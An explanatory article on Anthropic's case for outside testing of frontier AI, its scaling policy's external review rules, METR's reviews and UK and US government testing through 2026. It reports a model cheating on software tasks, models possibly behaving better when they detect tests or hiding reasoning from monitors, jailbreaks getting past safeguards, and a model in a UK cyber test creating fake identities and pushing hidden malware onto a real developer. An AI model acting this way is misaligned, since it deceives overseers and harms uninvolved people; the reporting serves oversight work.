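# Anthropic's public case for third-party testing of frontier AI

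## The argument for outside testing, from the 2024 essay to the 2026 proposals

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, has argued publicly since 2023 that outsiders should test the most powerful AI models, including its own, because it does not think the companies that build them should be their only judges. Its fullest statement of the case is the March 2024 essay *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*. By June 2026 the company wanted governments to make outside testing compulsory and to have the power to block dangerous models. In October 2026 it was defending a draft federal bill that safety advocates thought too weak.

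### What testing a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it by running an enormous amount of computation over text and other data. This produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. Engineers don't program its abilities individually, so the developer learns what the model can do mostly by testing it.

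Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted in 2023 to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the testing methods then in use. Testers can give a model multiple-choice questions or have another model write or grade the tests. They can also attack the model, which is called red teaming. For example, a biologist might spend days trying to get it to produce instructions for a weapon. The comment also acknowledges the limits of these methods. Multiple-choice scores may have little to do with how people use a chatbot, and good tests are slow to make (one test of social bias took seven doctoral students and a professor six months). A red team's failure to find a danger does not show that the danger is absent.

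A developer's own tests are hard to trust because the developer chooses the tests, decides when to stop looking, and may lose sales if it finds a problem. Even without lying, it can search less thoroughly than it could have, and outsiders can't easily tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one.

But most people skilled at drawing out a model's hidden abilities work at the AI companies, which is a problem for outside testers. From November 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, worked with Anthropic to assess whether the company's models could copy themselves and acquire resources. Anthropic told the NTIA that auditors still relied heavily on people who worked at the AI companies. It acknowledged that this created conflicts of interest and suggested that companies and auditors exchange staff as a partial remedy.

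### The March 2024 essay

The argument starts from a mismatch between frontier models and existing law. Regulators mostly work by sector or by use, with one body for drugs and another for aircraft. A frontier model has a vast number of uses, and every product built on it inherits some of its abilities and flaws. Anthropic concluded that somebody should examine the underlying model, in addition to the sector regulators' work.

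Anthropic was already testing its own models for dangerous misuse and accidents under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy from September 2023, and had undertaken to release only those that passed. But it called such testing "insufficient" because it depends on the decisions of individual private companies. Anthropic wanted broadly trusted tests that every frontier developer has to face, as makers of food, medicine, cars and aircraft do. It expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing before wide release.

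The argument requires both that test results be trustworthy and that every developer be tested. If one company hired a scrupulous outside tester, its competitors could go on as before, and a law requiring every developer to run tests could still let each one evaluate itself. Only a rule that binds everyone and brings in outsiders answers the complaint about self-governance, so the reasoning leads to legislation, although Anthropic was in no hurry to get there. The company also openly gave a more self-interested reason: a major accident would probably provoke hasty rules that were both stifling and ineffective, and it preferred rules that people had thought through in advance.

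Anthropic's 2024 essay proposed testing in two stages. First, a fast automated screen checks for a wide range of dangers and errs on the side of raising alarms. Anything it flags then goes to a slower test, probably with human experts trying to draw out the dangerous ability.

An example with invented numbers shows why the screen should err toward false alarms. Suppose a developer screens a new model on 200 dangerous tasks, 4 of which the model can really do. With a low threshold, the screen flags 30 tasks, including all 4 real ones. Experts spend some weeks on the 30 and clear 26. One of the remaining 4 is guiding a novice past a difficult step in growing a pathogen. With a higher threshold, the screen flags only 5 tasks and misses the pathogen one. The experts finish in days, but the developer releases the model with that ability undetected, because nobody rechecks the tasks the screen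 didn't flag. False alarms take up expert time, but that is a much smaller loss than missing a dangerous ability.

Anthropic said that if experts confirmed the pathogen problem in one of its own models, it would remove the ability from the public version or restrict it to customers whose identity it had checked. It would also make sure the relevant government agencies knew.

A model may do poorly on the screen's pathogen questions and answer them well only after fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of the task. Lowering the screen's alarm threshold may not help then. Anthropic already knew about this problem in 2023, when it told the NTIA that one-off tests, or tests through an ordinary customer's connection, were not enough for highly capable models, and that auditors must be able to fine-tune them. The 2024 essay does not specify how much access testers should get, an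 omission that one reader raised in a public comment. It also proposes that companies run the automated screen themselves. A developer with a lenient screen will send little to the experts, so the proposal depends heavily on the outsiders whom Anthropic wanted to "audit company testing procedures".

Anthropic wanted only a few of the tests to be compulsory, in cases where companies have poor incentives to police themselves. It proposed starting with national security, and gave biological weapons and complex cyberattacks as examples. Governments are well placed to test for these risks because they hold some of the secret knowledge that testers need. Private firms would do other work, either as subcontractors (as Gryphon Scientific had done for Anthropic) or under a legal mandate, much as accounting firms audit company books. Universities might also run their own testing programs.

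The scheme gives nobody the job of choosing the testers and sets no particular consequence for a developer whose model fails. The comparison with accountants makes the first gap more serious, because a company ordinarily hires and pays its own auditor. If the pathogen model failed, the steps that followed would all be ones Anthropic said it would take voluntarily, and a less careful developer could skip them all. Anthropic's defense at the time was that nobody yet knew what a good system looked like, and that companies and governments would have to learn by building trial versions. That is a fair reason to leave details open but a weaker one for not saying who decides.

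Anthropic tried to answer some objections in advance. One was regulatory capture, where a rich company bends the rules to suit itself. Anthropic replied that third-party testing builds expertise outside the large developers, whereas industry consortia may favor costly compliance that only large firms can afford. This holds only if the testers are independent in staffing and funding, and Anthropic's earlier comments to the NTIA about auditors suggest that this is hard to arrange. Anthropic also said the rules should cover only a narrow set of models with the largest computing budgets, to limit the burden on small firms. It conceded that accurate safety tests would favor richer companies if they were hard to run.

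Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were a harder case. Users can fine-tune their own copies, so the developer has to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning, while a company that keeps its weights private can also block misuse on its own servers. Anthropic thought the vast majority of existing models, perhaps all, were safe to publish, and treated the danger from future ones as an open question. But it mainly develops closed models and could benefit commercially from strict rules on open ones, and it admitted that it was "not an impartial actor here". It therefore wanted legitimate third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and apply the same tests to open and closed models. This may be the best argument in the essay, because a reader can accept it without trusting Anthropic's motives.

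### How the demand changed

Anthropic had asked for more a year earlier, in its 2023 comment. It wanted the government to mandate external red teaming as a condition of releasing advanced models, either through a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology or through researchers with access to the models. If a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards fell short, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also wanted developers to register large training runs with their governments, and suggested a cutoff of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. *Charting a path to AI accountability*, Anthropic's public summary of the comment, presents these measures among the company's core policy proposals.

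The 2023 comment included the consequence for failure that the 2024 essay lacks, but with conditions. Researchers still had to work out the risk threshold, and Anthropic wanted good red-teaming services in place before they became compulsory. By March 2024, the company gave these doubts more prominence. It now spoke of a "minimal viable policy", arguing that regulations are hard to remove once passed.

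In 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law that would require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce serious risks, and to issue a system card (a summary of tests, results and safeguards) when they release a model. It also endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill. Under this approach, developers still run the tests, but the public can read about them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two explanations for this period. The first is that nobody could say in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early rules might have missed the worst of them. He pointed to Anthropic's experience with voluntary policies, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. The second is that few policymakers would then go beyond a hands-off approach, and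 measures such as transparency laws felt like all that was possible. The 2023 request for a mandate was premature if the obstacle was too little knowledge, but if the obstacle was politics, the company retreated from something it still thought right. Amodei does not discuss the 2023 request, so it is hard to tell how much each consideration mattered.

Amodei thought both obstacles had shrunk by mid-2026. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's companion page to the essay, reports that the model had discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party, under a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the government blocking or reversing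 the release of models that fell short.

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), the legislative proposal that came with the essay, would cover developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its rules would address four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

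The framework partly fills the gaps left in 2024. Each developer must regularly engage at least one independent evaluator and give it an unredacted copy of the company's latest risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator then publishes a review and states any disagreement with the company's conclusions. This is closer to an audit than to the tests in the essay, and the framework does not include the essay's two-stage screen. The developer still picks the evaluator. Anthropic recognized the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from common funds so that they don't depend on a single developer.

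An agency could now also respond to failure by seeking fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problems and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Amodei's essay is firmer on this than the framework, which presents the blocking power as a range of options and allows lawmakers to start with something lighter. Even so, Anthropic went well beyond its main competitor, OpenAI, which had published its own plan eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on such plans from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

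### The draft bill of October 2026

On October 16, 2026 Politico published details of a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms:

- Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models.
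- The developer may pay the evaluator, provided that the payment does not depend on the results.
- An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of the kinds that the bill lists must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
- The government may block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

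Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the same figures.

The word "imminent" matters a lot. In June Anthropic had proposed that an agency could act on a finding of significant risk of catastrophic harm. A model that can help a novice grow a pathogen plausibly poses a significant risk from the day of its release, but lawyers could argue for a long time about whether that risk is imminent when nobody knows of a particular attacker.

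Critics measured the draft against the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress. Its sponsors in the House are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and according to the Institute for Law & AI the discussion draft that preceded it took them months of intense negotiation. (A rival was on the way in the Senate. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that her sources thought it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.)

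Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require outside evaluators. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, unlike the Act, the draft lets evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standards or holding a license. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that these evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This objection is hard for Anthropic to answer because the company raised it in June and proposed remedies that the draft leaves out.

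The blocking procedure drew even angrier responses. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Anthropic had been more consistent here, since the June framework had listed lawsuits as one way to restrain an overbearing agency. It also had some reason for caution. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had already targeted. That can justify a role for the courts, but it does not explain why the judge should be told to consider only the harms of blocking a model.

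Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was also in dispute. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would displace state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Calvin argued that it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and this draft seems unlikely to meet that condition. Hashim still found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

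Anthropic's account of the draft shifted as the criticism grew. A spokesperson first told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then said that it translated those ideas into legislative form for a few offices that had wanted to see them that way, and that it did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the bill. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for, and that this bill suggested Anthropic would be content with a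 compromise he found unacceptable.

Cimino had also said that some of the company's newer ideas were not yet ready to be drafted as legislation. On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They included testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within a company with almost the same access as an employee. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

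## The review rules in Anthropic's own policy, and the reviews so far

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a procedure for outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and must be published every three to six months. The policy requires this review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic judged that neither its February nor its August 2026 report met them, so every review so far has been voluntary.

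### From safety levels to Risk Reports

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic matched levels of capability with required safeguards. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added input from outside experts on the company's assessments of its models and safeguards. Such advice may well improve an assessment, but it is very different from a published verdict.

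Anthropic completely rewrote the policy for version 3.0, in February 2026, and dropped its promise to hold its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anyone who had relied on the old promise lost something. Anthropic's answer is that it always meant the policy to change over time and that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is right, though that freedom is much weaker than a duty to pause.

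In exchange, the company offered more disclosure. Each Risk Report must explain what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under the old policy, a reader could compare the safeguards with a list. The new policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, which makes outside judgment more important, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer that third parties with authority over every frontier developer decide which arguments are adequate. Until such third parties exist, it has external review, which it describes as an experiment.

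### When a review is compulsory

The rules below come from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still current in mid-November. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report that meets only one of these conditions needs no review.

A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important, so that a reader of the public version can't tell whether they agree with the conclusions. Four parties can make that judgment: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an Anthropic governance body separate from management.

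The LTBT has no such role in deciding whether a model is highly capable. That depends on whether Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress, and automated research is plausibly a major reason.

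Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year counts as double pace only if it brings about that much. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

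In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold by settling a disputed case. If AI doubles the pace of progress compared with what it would have been, but the pace is no faster than before, the threshold has not been crossed. In an invented example, progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain would otherwise take two years (3 × 3 = 9), yet the pace has only held steady. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of rapid self-improvement by AI systems, and a steady pace may stay steady. That seems reasonable for an alarm about runaway progress, but less suitable as a trigger for outside review, because outsiders would probably want to examine a company whose models do that much of its research even if progress isn't speeding up.

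Since version 3.2, of April 29, 2026, the LTBT has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, regardless of whether management thinks the threshold has been met. The review may be private. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the LTBT had not requested one for the August report, and thought that it should at least do so next time.

### What reviewers see and what they may publish

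Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and since April the LTBT has had to approve the choice. Reviewers need significant experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and in particular must understand how such tests can give misleading results. For example, a model might behave well only because it detects that it is in training.

Reviewers also need incentives to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Because of the word "entirely", a firm with one modest client outside the industry would pass this test. The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. The reviewing organization, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them in the organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors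 also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the LTBT. Within a week of that, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold from them only what the law forbids it to share or what it must hold back to preserve its legal rights. Several reviewers can divide the report, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

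Under this timetable, the review comes after the decision to release a model. A Risk Report covers models already in use as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the public could have a model for a couple of months before an outsider comments on the company's case for it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report. Even then, reviewers could only make recommendations. The procedure does not let them delay a release, a power Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 to give the government.

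In the review, the outside reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions: whether the stated reasons are fair, whether the cuts balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage bears on their disagreements. Assessing the redactions may be the more valuable task, because the public has no other way to tell a harmless cut from one that hides the weak point of an argument. Reviewers must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost and size, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

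However, the scope of the report also sets the scope of the review. Mowshowitz found it odd that the August report does not include cyberattacks among its core threats, since Anthropic's own legislative proposal covers them. He understood the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thought the company had to deal with the risk in practice.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover whether the company's conclusions were right, so a company could pass every year and still badly underestimate a danger. Anthropic's own review of the policy's first year lists the sort of faults that a procedural check can find. One round of tests finished three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several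 attempts (Anthropic, 2026).

Employees are meant to be another safeguard, because those who read the unredacted report can object if the public version hides too much. Before July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the full text. Version 3.4 guarantees it to at least 200 employees, and the others get a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some information material to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely. That still leaves many people who could object, but the passages withheld from other employees may be the most important.

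### METR's reviews, October 2025 to May 2026

The February 2026 Risk Report shows how the trigger works in practice. Earlier that month Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model, was below the threshold for automated research, while admitting that this was getting harder to establish and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Once the company had reached that conclusion, no amount of redaction could make a review compulsory. It went ahead with one anyway, by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed two of its reports on sabotage. (Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.)

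The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called it practice for obligations that the RSP might later impose. METR received the full text, an internal team's draft critique, sample data from earlier tests, and answers to a list of assumptions that it wanted Anthropic to confirm.

One of those assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intent. Training that penalizes suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have been more confident than its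 evidence justified, though there is no sign of bad faith. It discovered the problem because an outside reviewer knew enough to ask for details.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant issues, down from six in an earlier draft, and METR credits Anthropic with fixing many of the problems it had raised. METR agreed that the risk was very low and that the redactions were justified. It still thought that Opus 4 might have bad aims that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might miss them. METR's own checks were also limited, because it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the model and was able to interview only one employee about the answers to its list.

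METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and found they had little influence on its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections. First, the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognized them as tests, and METR knew of misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long software tasks, for instance, METR found Opus 4.6 cheating in more than 10% of runs. Second, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones, but not its objection to the survey.

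The same survey was the main evidence in the February Risk Report's section on automated research, which METR reviewed in May. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so sixteen people could all have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%.

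Five of the 16 participants initially chose a less reassuring answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought the wording might have nudged people toward low answers, because the key question was in a table of questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

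In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the absence of credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research after months of public use. It also argued that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation, because progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption.

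This review also exposed a gap in the redaction test. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the report depended heavily on unpublished material, including the survey, internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress. Because evidence left out of a report doesn't count as a redaction, a thin report could pass as more lightly redacted than a thorough one with some passages blacked out.

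Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not use the veto, and its only redaction was to have METR reword one minor point in March so that it revealed less. METR wanted the veto removed, but Anthropic still had it in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. A compulsory review would leave the reviewer free to publish anything that wasn't confidential, so the voluntary reviews have given the public weaker guarantees than the policy describes.

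The 30-day target looks achievable for some reports and tight for others. METR's March review came out 29 days after work began. The review of the February Risk Report took 52 days to reach its final text, and by then Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. A more basic difficulty is that both reviews drew on weeks or months of public use, which nobody can draw on before a release. METR was right to count that evidence, but it is hard to know whether it could have vouched for Opus 4.6 in advance.

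### The threshold in late 2026

By August 2026 it was a very close question whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In the public version of that month's Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it thought a factor above 2 plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic,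 leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it.

No estimate of this kind is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, yet half of the test for a compulsory review depended on whether Anthropic put its own figure above or below 2. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stay below. Under the policy, if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it must delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. However, Anthropic showed METR the private report without being obliged to, and METR published its disagreement. The system worked tolerably well here, but only because Anthropic was willing to cooperate. Even then, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

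On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, as the policy allows. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

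The policy can be read in two ways on whether an outside review is now compulsory. A trend can meet the threshold, but "highly capable" describes a model. On a narrow reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its released models has, so the next Risk Report needs no review. On a broader reading, the models in use should count because they are helping to drive the acceleration. The policy's table of plans for this threshold supports the broader reading, since it includes external review by a disinterested party and doesn't mention redactions. However, a footnote describes those plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere in the policy, which supports the narrow reading. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and in the November filing Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

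## Testing by the UK and US governments

Government testers in Britain and the United States have examined Claude models under voluntary agreements since 2024, often before release. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's testers, and Politico then reported that the White House wanted American officials to check new models before the British did. In October, the UK government said its access would continue.

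### From Bletchley to the first joint test

In November 2023, the UK government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. At the summit, several governments and leading AI companies, including Anthropic, agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and left the practical details for later. In Britain, a new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) took on this work. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

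Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading labs still weren't giving UK AISI their models before release. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The timing was awkward, because Anthropic had published its essay making the case for government testing only a month earlier. The two positions are compatible, though, since a lab that supports testing still has to work out how to share an unreleased model securely and how long a launch can wait for results.

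Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic gave the model to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tested it and shared the results with its US counterpart under a partnership between the two governments. Anthropic mentioned the testing in its launch announcement but did not give the results.

The American counterpart was the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive access to their major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on October 22, and the institutes published their report on November 19.

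They looked at four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. They asked the model questions, gave it multi-step tasks to carry out with software tools, and had experts probe it by hand. For comparison they used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The main scores were:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
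|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges solved (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Improving a machine learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks solved (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks solved (UK) | 47% | 35% |

The institutes warned that they had limited time and resources, and that a longer study could have covered more. The model scored somewhat better than its rivals on some tasks and no better on others, which was useful to know but gave no cause for alarm.

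The results on safeguards were worse. Both institutes tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards, and most of them worked. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. The arrangement did not require Anthropic to fix the problem before release. That probably mattered little in 2024, when the model could give a would-be attacker little help, but it would matter a great deal with a more capable model.

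### How the testing developed in 2025 and 2026

The testers' feedback had a clearer effect in 2025. By then the US institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both bodies were testing prototypes of Anthropic's safeguards as well as its models. In September 2025 Anthropic described their work on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. The government teams found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. It attributed the teams' success partly to the extent of their access, which included internal documentation and versions of the models without safeguards. This is good evidence that testers with no power to compel changes can still influence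 a product, at least when the company wants their feedback.

The most striking results of 2026 concerned hacking, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing since 2023 with progressively harder tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on April 7, did somewhat better than earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text, and improved much more on simulated attacks with many steps. A month later, AISI tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, which are mock networks built for practicing attacks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

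In June Anthropic released another model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. UK AISI ran Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on capture-the-flag challenges with the classifiers turned off, to see what the models could do without them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for exercise targets. In the most serious case, it created fake identities, submitted code with hidden malware to a real project and pressed a developer to accept it.

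UK AISI published this in August, although it reflected badly on both Anthropic and the institute, whose test had reached strangers on the internet. A tester that depended on Anthropic for its next contract might have hesitated to publish it. But the institute also relied on the developers' cooperation, since it could run the test only because they had agreed to turn off their classifiers.

### What the agreements give a government

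NIST's summary of the 2024 agreement describes early and continued access, joint research, and feedback to the company on possible safety improvements. As far as the published terms show, the US government has no right to demand a particular model and no power to delay or stop a release. UK AISI's access is voluntary too.

On paper, testing remains voluntary under current US rules. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government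 to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The order also shifts the lead on testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, which must consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, among other bodies. The public may learn less, because classified tests are unlikely to produce anything like the joint report of 2024. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that concern about secrecy was already growing by September.

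Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form and points to how much administrative structure the order builds around it. The Trump administration then showed that it could stop a model by other means. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, it placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone.

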